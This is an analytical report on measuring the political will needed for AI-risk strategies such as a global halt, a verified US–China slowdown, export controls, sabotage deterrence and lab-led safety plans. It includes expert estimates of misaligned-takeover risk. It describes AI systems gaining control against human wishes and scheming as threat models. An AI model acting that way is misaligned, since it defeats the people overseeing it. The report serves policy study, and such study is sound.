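# Measuring the political will that different AI risk strategies would need

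## The strategies and the meaning of political will

Strategies for reducing the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) range from an enforced worldwide halt in AI development to voluntary safety work by a single company. They differ in how many governments and firms have to act, what each has to give up, and how long the effort has to last. Writers on AI policy often use the single phrase "political will" to cover all these demands. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks five plans in descending order of political will, from strong international cooperation to a small team inside a company that gives safety little backing. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build the ability to halt AI development, to be used if and when there is the will to do so. Both works treat political will as a quantity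 that plans require and societies have in varying amounts, but it is less clear whether anyone can measure it.

### Why some people expect dangerous AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most mental work. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, worry most about the next step, superintelligence, which is AI that far surpasses humanity in every strategically important activity. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting a huge network of numbers until its output scores well, rather than by writing its goals directly. They then have to work out from its behaviour what it has learned. Barnett and Scher hold that the field barely understands the resulting systems and has no robust way to steer them. A system with goals its makers never intended and more ability than its overseers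 could gain lasting control against human wishes, an outcome called *misaligned takeover*. They also fear that people will use AI to make biological weapons, that great powers will fight over it, and that an authoritarian regime will use it to make its rule permanent.

Present systems are already somewhat misaligned, but people still get useful work out of them. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives reasons to expect the problem to grow: more capable systems will act more independently, scheme more coherently and face options unlike anything in their training. The news outlet Semafor, however, reported that AI "accelerationists" dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Much of the disagreement is about how well today's methods of training and monitoring will work on future systems. The answer affects how much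 people should want a demanding strategy, and how many do want one, but it doesn't change what the strategy requires.

*Compute* means the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI, or the amount of calculation those machines do. Regulators like to target it because it is physical and comes from few places. Only a handful of companies, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, can design AI chips, and only a handful of factories can make them. Most of the finished chips sit in enormous data centres that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. This advantage is temporary because chips and algorithms improve every year. Astral Codex Ten warns that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, no inspector could be sure of finding every relevant machine.

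A developer's *lead* is how far ahead it is of its nearest competitor. Its *lead time* is the number of months or years it can spend on safety before that competitor catches up. A company with nine months of lead time can spend up to nine months on caution without falling behind, but a company with no lead falls behind if it pauses at all. Governments reason the same way about each other, so officials who would like to slow down tend to ask first what China, or America, would do with the time. An agreement to slow down together gives everyone lead time.

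### The strategies

A *global halt* is an enforced international stop to developing AI beyond a set capability, with no fixed end date. Barnett and Scher would lift it only when the field is justifiably confident that work can resume without catastrophe, which might take decades. They call the legal, technical and institutional infrastructure for a halt an "Off Switch". A government could favour building it without yet wanting to use it.

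Under a *verified slowdown*, an international agreement limits the pace of AI development, and each party can check that pace. Unlike a halt, a slowdown allows capabilities to keep rising while it is in force. The best-known example is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor described the plan as a temporary pause, so labels don't reliably show which strategy a plan proposes.

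*Compute governance* covers rules that steer AI by tracking, licensing or limiting chips and data centres. A halt or a slowdown would rely on such rules, but governments can also adopt them without a treaty, alone or with allies. For example, they could require chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers.

*Denial* and *sabotage* are strategies a government uses against a rival rather than in cooperation with it. Denial means withholding chips, equipment or know-how. Sabotage means damaging the rival's AI projects through cyberattacks or physical means. Barnett and Scher describe a world in which the threat of sabotage alone keeps every country's AI development slow. They doubt this would be stable, because it lasts only while each side can monitor and sabotage the other's projects.

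*Domestic regulation* is a country's legal requirements for developers in its jurisdiction, such as testing systems, reporting accidents or holding a licence. It doesn't need other countries' consent, but it has little direct effect on foreign developers.

In a *lab-led plan*, an AI company uses its lead, staff and compute for safety even though no law requires it to. Greenblatt imagines a company that is two to nine months ahead of its competitors and uses that time for safety.

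In an *unrestrained race*, companies or governments develop AI as fast as they can and work on safety only as far as competition allows. The racers may be lightly regulated private firms or states. Barnett and Scher, for example, consider a US national project that races for unilateral control over AI worldwide. Such a project would take a great deal of political will, all of it in support of developing AI faster.

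### What political scientists mean by political will

People joke that political will is defined only by its absence, and *Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) set out to give a better definition. Its short version is the extent to which key decision-makers are committed to a specific solution to a specific problem. The longer version has four parts, and a shortfall in any one can defeat a policy.

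A policy needs a sufficient set of decision-makers, meaning enough of them to approve, carry out and enforce it, with no opponent outside the set able to block it. Political scientists use the term "veto players" for actors who must agree to a change or at least be indifferent to it. In the American health-care fight of 2009 and 2010, reformers needed the president and a majority in both houses of Congress, but Senate rules also let opponents prevent a vote unless 60 senators voted to end debate. The Democrats then lost their sixtieth seat in a special election in Massachusetts.

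Those decision-makers must also share an understanding of the problem and have it on their formal agenda. Two officials may both give alarmed speeches about AI, but if one fears that China will get it first and the other fears that nobody can control it, they are not yet working on the same problem.

The third part, commitment, is the core of the concept and the hardest part to observe. The fourth part requires decision-makers to support the same remedy, understood in the same way, and that remedy must be one that could work. For example, American politicians of both parties agreed that the Social Security pension system faced a funding shortfall, but some wanted private accounts and others wanted higher taxes and lower benefits, and no substantial action followed. Post and colleagues also use this requirement to discount imitation will, such as passing a law without funding it, firing a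 scapegoat, or studying an issue "to death".

Political will is therefore always specific to one remedy, in one place, at one time. A legislature might have plenty of will for accident reporting and none for a halt to AI development, and a speech about "taking AI risk seriously" is weak evidence of its will for either.

Derick Brinkerhoff, who studied anti-corruption programmes, offered signs to look for in U4's *Unpacking the concept of political will to confront corruption* (2010), a brief from a resource centre on corruption. He lists seven:

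- the push for the policy comes at least partly from the government itself, not wholly from outsiders;
- officials chose it after weighing options, costs and likely results;
- they mobilise legislators, business and civic groups behind it;
- they commit themselves in public and assign resources;
- they apply credible sanctions;
- they keep up the effort over time;
- they track results and adapt.

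Brinkerhoff treats political will as a matter of degree rather than as simply present or absent, and he allows for negative will, where powerful people work to undermine a reform. Post and colleagues also accept degrees but keep a threshold, because a bill either passes or fails. Both are right, because the threshold is a property of the strategy and the degree is a property of the decision-makers. A strategy's *required will* is the commitment decision-makers would need to adopt it, enforce it and keep it up. The *available will* is the commitment they have at a given time.

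### Public support, salience and capacity

Political will differs from majority opinion, even in a democracy. Elections link the two, but Post and colleagues point out that constituents often do not know or say what they want, and that they want different things. Party donors, industries and foreign governments also pressure decision-makers. In *Defining Public Will*, Raile, Raile and colleagues (2014) argue that even *public* will differs from a majority in a poll, because it includes a resolve to act and to sustain collective action.

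*Salience* is how much weight people give an issue when they vote, donate or set an agenda, whichever side they take. Someone can favour strict AI laws without ever basing a vote on them. Because attention is limited, one concern can also displace another without anyone changing their mind. Pedley (2024), in *Understanding change as politics not political will*, a note for the British government, cites the claim that after the September 11 attacks the United States and its partners gave corruption-related financial crime a lower priority than terrorism. Pedley also borrows three conditions from the scholar Carmen Malena: leaders act when they want to, when they can, and when they must, meaning that some pressure has made inaction damaging to them. Much of that pressure comes from salience.

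Writers disagree about whether *capacity*, the "can", is part of political will. Post and colleagues include it because politicians can pretend to support a programme while denying it money and staff. Brinkerhoff separates the two but admits that they interact, because officials who doubt they have the means to succeed may decide it is safer not to try, which looks like unwillingness to outsiders. The separation seems worth keeping for AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, the devices that would let two rival governments monitor each other's data centres are one to two years from being ready, so a government that wanted a verified slowdown tomorrow would lack the tools, however strong its will. Refusing to pay for the tools, though, would be evidence about its will. Barnett and Scher's Off Switch relies on this distinction, since it asks governments to build capacity before they have the will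 to use it.

### Feasibility

Philosophers have studied a related idea, feasibility. *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) defines a state of affairs as feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about. It proposes two tests, which *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017) reproduces. An action passes the binary test if it is compatible with every hard constraint, such as the laws of logic and nature. Under the scalar test, one outcome is more feasible than another if an agent who tries for it is more likely to succeed, given soft constraints such as economic conditions, institutions and culture. *Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith, 2012) expresses both tests using conditional probability. For an outcome O and an action A open to some agent, O is feasible in the binary sense if P(O | A) is above zero for at least one A, and its degree of feasibility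 is P(O | A) for the best A available.

A global halt easily passes the binary test, because it is physically possible for everyone to stop training larger models. Every other strategy above also passes, so only the scalar test distinguishes the strategies.

Both tests assume that the agent tries, for the moral reason that unwillingness should not excuse anyone, as it would if "I won't" counted as "I can't". *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey, 2025) quotes David Estlund's example of dancing like a chicken in front of your boss, which is easy even though you will almost certainly never do it. Other people's motivation does count as a soft constraint, so the feasibility of a halt depends on whose options are being assessed. Beijing's reluctance is an obstacle for an American president but Washington's is not, while a campaigner with no office has to treat both as obstacles.

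This makes for poor forecasting. As *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* objects, the assumption that people try leaves out whatever stops them from trying. Carey answers that feasibility judgments have several uses. To assign blame, one needs the chance of success given an attempt. To choose a strategy, one also needs the chance that anybody makes the attempt. If a policy cannot come about unless someone tries, the two combine simply:

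P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Political will mostly affects the first factor. In an agreement between rivals it also affects the second, because each government's chance of success depends on the other's will. Two governments may each be willing to slow down if the other does, yet neither slows down. Pedley's note treats such cases as collective action problems, which outsiders mistake for a lack of will. It seems more exact to say that each government is willing on the condition that the other slows down too, but has no way to check whether that condition holds.

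Feasibility also changes with time. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, repeats Lawford-Smith's illustration that a person who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it today but can take lessons and speak it later. Similarly, an unenforceable halt might become enforceable if somebody builds the monitoring equipment. But Lawford-Smith does not want to call ending world poverty feasible merely because countries could do it if they all took the right steps, since that would ignore the difficulty of getting them to act together. An assessment of a halt should also account for that difficulty.

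### The circularity objection

If commentators judge whether political will existed by whether a treaty passed, they cannot then use political will to explain the result. The Duke Center for International Development's *Corruption and Political Will* describes this as a "black-box" effect, and Transparency International's *Topic Guide Political Will* makes much the same complaint. The Developmental Leadership Program, a research programme on reform, calls the term "a turn of phrase masquerading as an explanation". Post and colleagues concede that evidence of will has usually been indirect and retrospective.

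Political will should be measured by signs that come before the action. Of the signs on Brinkerhoff's list, government initiative, analysis of options, coalition-building, and public commitments backed by money can all appear before a government adopts a policy. Sanctions, continuity and adaptation mostly appear afterwards, so they help to forecast whether a policy will last but cannot explain why it passed. Early signs deserve the most weight when they require a leader or government to risk or give up something. A leader who breaks a promise made before a large audience loses reputation, and a budget line takes money from something else. Inaction is weaker evidence of a lack of will than it looks, because incapacity or a feud between ministries can also cause it.

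As a sceptic could point out, an early budget line is itself a small action whose cause is still unexplained, but this does not matter much for forecasting. Unlike the old usage of "political will", the claim that costly early commitments predict adoption could be proved false, because governments might make them and then do nothing despite having the means. Judging sincerity is harder, since politicians know that people watch these signs and can stage some of them.

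Estimates of required will can be circular in the same way. If the only evidence that a halt needed more will than existed is that no halt occurred, the estimate doesn't show how much will a halt needs. It has to be based on the terms of the strategy and made before the outcome is known.

### Required will in five parts

The breakdown below is this report's own. It draws on the definitions above, but none of their authors proposes it.

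1. *Whose consent the strategy needs.* A lab-led plan may need one chief executive and a board. A treaty needs several governments, and inside each of them every veto player who could refuse to ratify or enforce it.
2. *What each party gives up.* This includes profit, military advantage and the benefits of AI that arrive late, and also the hope of winning the race. A country that is behind gives up less of that hope than the leader does.
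3. *How intrusive the checks are.* Publishing a safety policy costs little. Admitting a rival's inspectors to a data centre costs a good deal, to security services above all.
4. *How long the commitment must last.* Nine months can fit within one leader's term. Decades will outlast every official who signed.
5. *How easily one party can undo it.* Some arrangements survive a defector. Others collapse when a single government or company leaves, and they need steady commitment from everyone throughout.

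The parts trade off against each other. Intrusive checks are hard to accept, but they let governments agree without trusting one another, so a more demanding third part can make consent easier to get. Procedure also affects how much will a policy needs. Members of the US Congress used to protect the military bases in their own districts, so surplus bases stayed open. In the late 1980s Congress had a bipartisan commission choose which bases to close, and let itself and the president only accept or reject the whole list. Post and colleagues cite this as a way out of deadlock. Each closure still caused the same local losses, but a single member could no longer block it, so the policy needed less will than before.

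The five parts of political will have no common unit, so one strategy clearly requires more will than another only if it requires at least as much on every part and more on at least one. By this test, a global halt requires more will than a company's voluntary nine months. Sabotage and a verified slowdown can't be ranked this way, because sabotage needs only one government's consent and no inspectors, but that government must accept the risk of war.

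## What each strategy asks of governments and companies

AI proposals usually set out their terms before any government tries to carry them out, so those terms are the best available evidence of the political will required. The evidence is imperfect because advocates have reasons to make a plan look easy and negotiators would change most of the numbers. Still, a clause that lets a rival's inspectors into a country's data centres requires much the same of that country whoever wrote it.

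### A global halt

The most detailed terms for a halt come from the institute where Barnett and Scher work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. Amendments would take effect once the Council agreed, so every other government would be accepting future changes it could not vote on.

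The training rules count FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that a computer performs while training a model:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a new model.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, nobody may give an existing model further training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must show inspectors its code and data, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
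- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

Companies had already trained models above the top limit when it was proposed, so governments would be banning something their companies had already done. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to move into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. The chip limit fits the training limits. At half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they reach 10²² FLOP in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. The deadline fits less well with Scher and colleagues' timetable, which has governments registering clusters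 of 100 chips by day 100 and clusters of 16 only in the second year. A government that signed in good faith could therefore be in breach after four months.

Restrictions on research may be harder to accept than restrictions on chips, and the proposal acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Governments would ban or control work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. The ban would also cover teaching and publishing on prohibited topics. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

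The paper proposes these limits because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a forbidden model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. To enforce the research ban, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The paper estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, which is a manageable number. The main chip companies employ around a million people.

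Inspectors would have continuous access to declared data centres. They could also visit suspected secret sites up to 20 times a year in each country, and the host would have to admit them within 24 hours. But these visits would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. That makes the treaty easier to sign, but it also leaves more of the checking to each side's spies.

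Countries outside the agreement would get no AI chips and no equipment for making them. If any country, member or not, appeared to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers, and as a last resort use military force against its AI hardware. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A leader who signed would need to be willing to bomb a data centre abroad and accept, at least on paper, a strike at home. The agreement has no end date, and a member could leave with 12 months' notice but would have to hand over or disable its covered chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

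Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It would also create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think a race would be worse in every way that matters, but they say the political will for their treaty does not exist. They therefore sketch a gradual route that starts with joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals, and moves on to yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. These early steps need far less will than the treaty, but they don't prevent any training runs.

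### A verified slowdown

AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Its main demands, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), are slower research, more openness from AI companies, and power spread over more companies and countries. The plan begins much as a halt would. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country publicly declares its compute and the whole world pauses new training runs. During the pause, inspectors check that chips are only doing *inference*, which means running existing models.

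The two governments then take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down existing ones. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Owners would move these to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors may inspect. Training then resumes under a shared ceiling on capability, which both governments raise at the same rate. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the most gifted humans, and use AI systems of that level to work on alignment.

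Companies would also lose their trade secrets. *total research transparency would be nice* calls open research the plan's main mechanism, because it lets each side see what the other is working on and argue about what to forbid. hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, adds that companies would have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. This is partly meant to remove the reward for racing, since nobody could keep a discovery to themselves. A critic replied that researchers like to publish and might work harder if their employers let them. According to a comment on AI Futures Project's forum post, a member of the team has since conceded that most of the slowdown will have to come from regulation.

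The plan's most unusual demand is that the United States and China put their data centres abroad. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would stop working without regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. China's data centres would go to Canada and depend on messages from the United States. If either side broke the agreement, the other would cut off the messages and destroy the data centres.

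Governments would need political will to carry out this threat as well as to agree to it. Forethought points out that the victim of a breach would lose its own data centres in the exchange. Both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry to stop the violator from rebuilding quickly. By then, these might make up most of the physical economy, and future leaders would need to be willing to destroy them within days. Forethought suggests that governments might eventually let AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval, which would be a remarkable power to give away.

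*Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on AI 2040, finds no procedure for settling disputes short of this destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning on the job, and governments disagree about whether to allow it. A treaty would normally specify who decides. Until someone writes that provision, nobody can fully assess how much authority the parties would be giving up.

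The checks also depend on equipment that governments have not yet built. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that countries could verify compliance with rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. One such scheme needs special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre that can analyse sensitive information without exposing it.

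In return, the parties would gain much more than they would from a halt. China is behind, so a guaranteed tie would improve its position. The United States would give up much of its lead. On Forethought's figures, its compute advantage over China would shrink from 10 to 1 before the deal to less than 2 to 1 in 2040. But it would no longer have to fear losing the race, and both economies would grow extremely fast. Voters would still have to accept living mainly on a state dividend, because only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, as Rodriguez and Cox note in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

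All of this assumes that leaders accept the plan's account of the problem. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement objected that few politicians connect AI policy with China policy, and that a government that did believe in superintelligence would probably take over the AI companies instead of regulating them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. That is a fair criticism of *AI 2040* as a forecast, but *AI 2040* isn't presented as one and gives its scenario a 3 to 15% chance of happening. The criticism matters less here because this report uses the plan as a list of demands.

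### Domestic pacing

A government can also slow its own companies without waiting for anyone else. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described four ways to do it:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their most capable models, including those they use only internally. The government could enforce this by making them spend all their compute on running existing models for customers.
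- **Compute minimums.** Companies spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish. That leaves 5% for making AI more capable.
- **Old models only.** Companies may use AI to help with AI research only if that AI finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A risk cap.** Independent assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company must keep it below a limit.

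The authors would start with the pause and then choose either the compute minimums or the rule about old models. They think the risk cap would be the best option if done well, but that it would also be the hardest to run and the easiest for a hostile government to abuse.

The publication rule in the compute minimums reduces what regulators have to do. Safety research and capabilities research overlap, and companies can tell them apart better than officials can. If a company has to publish whatever it does with the compute it sets aside for safety, it gains little by secretly using that compute to improve its models, because it would be paying for results that its competitors could also use. Auditors then mainly have to check that the company published the work.

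The risk cap needs a different sort of courage, because officials would have to sign a document that permits a large chance of AI takeover and explain that the alternative was worse. In the worked example, racing ahead carries a 75% chance of takeover, and a well-run cap reduces it to about 40%, or roughly 1% per company per month. These figures are consistent, since three companies that each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months reach a total of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. The American aviation regulator, by comparison, allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

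Domestic pacing needs only one government, although some versions would need Congress. Auditors would have the same access as an ordinary employee. The commitment would also be short, because foreign competitors would keep working. AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying them. Scher and colleagues had earlier estimated around six months. So a government determined to stay ahead could promise at most a year of restraint, unless China slowed down too.

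### Export controls and location checks

Export controls target a rival's compute instead of the country's own. They need the consent of the exporting government and usually of its allies, because the supply chain crosses several borders. According to Scher and colleagues, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors.

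Export controls burden chipmakers and friendly countries as well as the rival. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes a since-abandoned American framework that capped chip exports to a middle tier of countries and required large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. Countries in that tier would also have had to follow American standards to get more chips. The strongest resistance to a policy aimed at a rival can come from domestic companies. Forethought reports that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove controls on its chips.

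Export controls also need people to enforce them. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Location checks would make chips report where they are. A software update could add the checks to existing chips, but owners could refuse to install it, and a determined state could probably defeat the checks. Stronger controls built into the hardware might take two to five years to develop. For location checks, governments would mainly need to fund research, and chipmakers would need to redesign their products.

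### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modeled on nuclear deterrence. If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals sabotage the attempt before it succeeds. The paper argues that this could work because AI projects are relatively easy to damage.

The scheme doesn't need a treaty, but governments would have to do more than prepare cyberattacks. They would have to make clear which actions would provoke which response, build data centres away from cities, let rivals see enough of them to avoid false alarms, and know where AI chips are. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post that summarises the paper, adds round-the-clock cameras, physical inspections, ownership records for chips and tougher enforcement of export controls. It also prioritises protecting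 AI companies from terrorists over making them secure against a superpower.

Together, these measures would require a government to leave one of its most valuable industries open to attack by a rival and stay calm when the rival damages it, which is what defence ministries exist to prevent. Scher and colleagues' treaty also permits attacks, but only after members have agreed on what counts as a violation. Under deterrence alone, each government decides for itself, which probably makes war more likely.

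### Lab-led plans

A lab-led plan needs only a chief executive and a board to agree. They have three things to give up, and the first is lead time. If a company is L months ahead and starts to develop AI at a fraction f of its rival's speed, it loses 1 − f months of its lead every month, and the lead runs out after L / (1 − f) months. A six-month lead lasts six months if the company stops and a year if it works at half speed. Greenblatt's range of two to nine months would allow four to eighteen months at half speed, if the rival doesn't accelerate.

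The board also gives up compute. AI Futures Project suggests that all companies devote 25% of their compute to safety, starting at perhaps 5%, but if one company does this alone, its competitors don't make the same sacrifice. The company loses either progress or revenue. If a company earns $10 billion a year by running models for customers on half of its compute, moving a tenth of its total compute from customers to safety would lose it about $2 billion a year. Safer ways of building AI may lead to larger losses. The project gives the example of companies agreeing to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. A careful company might also have to withdraw a misbehaving model that its own engineers rely on.

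Companies that trust the same risk assessments could agree to slow down together, each easing off a little when the others do. But AI Futures Project calls this very fragile, since any leading company could defect and restart the race. It also expects few companies to volunteer even the information that assessors would need, because sharing it would hurt them competitively.

### Scoring the strategies

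The table scores each strategy from 1 (little) to 5 (a great deal) on each of the five parts of required will. The scores are judgments based on the terms above and shouldn't be added up. The table leaves out an unrestrained race because it needs commitment to speed instead of restraint.

| Strategy | Whose consent | What they give up | Intrusive checks | Duration | Ease of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
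| Global halt | 5: the US and China, then nearly every state | 5: progress in general-purpose AI, and the US lead | 4: inspectors in data centres, interviews with researchers | 5: possibly decades | 4: chips still exist, so a defector could restart |
| Verified slowdown | 4: the US and China, plus the countries that host their data centres | 3: a training pause and much of the US lead, in return for later growth | 5: rivals audit data centres and see all research | 4: about ten years | 5: compute keeps growing, so a defector could move very fast |
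| Domestic pacing | 2: one government, perhaps including its legislature | 3: most compute for AI development, and part of the national lead | 3: auditors with an employee's access | 2: about a year | 3: the next president could end it |
| Export controls | 3: the exporter and allied suppliers | 2: chip sales and some goodwill | 2: ownership records and location checks | 4: as long as the rival needs foreign chips | 3: one supplier could open a large gap |
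| Deterrence by sabotage | 2: each government decides alone | 4: well-protected data centres, and some safety from war | 2: spying, and data centres that rivals can see | 4: as long as anyone might build superintelligence | 4: fails if one side hides or hardens its projects |
| Lab-led plan | 1: a chief executive and a board | 2: one company's lead, compute and revenue | 1: none required | 1: months | 3: the board can reverse it at any time |

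Neither the halt nor the slowdown clearly needs more political will than the other. The halt requires more consent, larger losses and a longer commitment, while the slowdown requires more intrusive checks and is easier for one party to wreck. Changing any single score by one point would not put either strategy ahead on every part.

Much of the difference comes from the rules. Inspectors enforcing a halt mostly have to check whether training runs are too large. Under a slowdown, officials must also judge which new techniques are dangerous and how quickly to raise the ceiling. A commenter on AI Futures Project's forum post imagined an American agency with 200 staff that suspects an Indian company's new training method has made its AI subtly smarter. By the time the two countries' regulators have talked, European and American companies have copied the method. The commenter trusts governments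 much more to control chips and factories, which are physical, than to control algorithms. A halt has a similar problem, because officials enforcing its research ban must decide what counts as forbidden work.

The ranking of a slowdown above domestic pacing is less certain, because it depends on the two having equal scores for what the parties give up. An American official who believes that pausing alone would hand the lead to China might score that loss at 4 or 5. The official could then find a joint slowdown easier to support, despite the inspectors, because China would also give something up.

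The same commenter asked why leaders with enough will for a slowdown wouldn't dismantle the chip supply chain instead. Governments could destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. The commenter estimated that if the agreement later collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train advanced AI again. The main political obstacles to either a slowdown or dismantling would be the initial stock market crash and the outcry from industry. The commenter guessed that the crash from announcing a slowdown would still be 30 to 50% as large as the crash from dismantling, since investors couldn't be sure that the pause would ever end.

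In its reply, AI Futures Project largely agreed that leaders willing to adopt Plan A might well be willing to dismantle the supply chain, and that the result might be as good or better. Its main worry was that a secret project with 100,000 chips would confer more power if nobody else had many. Another participant thought the commenter had overestimated the slowdown's effect on markets, because investors would also see a good chance that training would soon resume.

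Political will is specific to a remedy. China's leaders might accept a slowdown because it gives them a tie and rapid growth, but refuse to destroy a chip industry they have spent years building. AI companies that could live with a ceiling on capability would fight their own abolition. This weakens the commenter's argument, which works best if will is a general willingness to bear pain, so that a leader who can accept half a crash can probably accept a whole one. However, the slowdown's benefits arrive years after the crash, and a president who faces an election in between may not see much difference between the strategies.

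## Expert estimates that compare the strategies

The terms of a strategy show what governments and companies would have to give up, but not how much safety they would gain. A few researchers have estimated that gain for several levels of political will. Their estimates are guesses about unprecedented events, but readers can check what they imply and which disagreements change the conclusion.

### Greenblatt's five levels of will

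Greenblatt sorts possible futures by their level of political will and describes a sensible plan for each level. More political will allows more lead time, which is used for safety work.

- **Plan A.** Strong international cooperation buys about ten years. Developers invest heavily in safety, and AI capabilities rise slowly.
- **Plan B.** The US government secures one to three years for a focused safety effort.
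- **Plan C.** The leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months. It aims for a quick "handoff", in which AI systems take over the remaining safety work, even if its methods are "janky".
- **Plan D.** The company's leaders give safety little support. A small internal team with limited compute tries to get useful research out of the AI systems and to make a handoff plausibly safe.
- **Plan E.** Almost nobody is trying, so the main task is to raise political will.

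Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, but he concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, and he stresses the role of company staff and leaders. He weighs how dangerous each level of political will is against how likely it is to occur. For example, a research programme designed for ten years of lead time is of little use to a company that has only four months.

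The framework separates work that tries to raise the level of political will from work that tries to do better with a given level, for example by finding safety methods that a small team could use in a hurry.

### The *AI 2040* comparison

Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others, including Eli Lifland, who wrote its supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*. Hamamoto (2026) reports the supplement's main figures in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business readers. For each plan, Lifland assumes an attempt starting in early 2029 and gives a median across better and worse ways of carrying it out. "Takeoff" in the table means the time between AI that can automate coding and AI that can take over.

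| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | about 2 years (cyberattacks) or 3 (physical attacks) | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: lab-led plan | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
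| D: race | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The last column gives the range across five authors: Lifland, Greenblatt, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs AI Futures Project. The other figures are Lifland's alone.

The plan letters in *AI 2040* don't quite match Greenblatt's. His Plan B covers any way the US government might gain a few years, whereas *AI 2040* defines Plan B by sabotage and gives domestic regulation its own category. Lifland counts a lab-led plan only if it slows development by at least a month, and domestic regulation only if it slows development by at least two. A race is Plan D if developers spend at least 1% of their resources on safety, and Plan E if they spend less.

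The table gives rough values for the two factors in the feasibility formula, the chance that someone attempts a plan and the chance that the attempt succeeds. For a verified slowdown, multiplying the authors' odds by Lifland's 72% gives a 2 to 11% chance that the slowdown happens and people avoid a misaligned takeover. The same calculation for the race gives 6 to 12.5%. The most dangerous plan in the table may therefore account for at least as many of the good outcomes as the safest one, because it is more likely to happen.

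In Lifland's estimates, each increase in political will adds a different amount of safety. A lab-led plan is 15 points safer than a race, although its takeoff is only about five weeks longer, so Lifland presumably expects most of the gain to come from how the company uses its time and compute. Adding domestic regulation brings another five points, and moving from there to a verified slowdown brings 27 more. By these estimates, a campaigner who wins a national law but no treaty would achieve only a small part of the available benefit.

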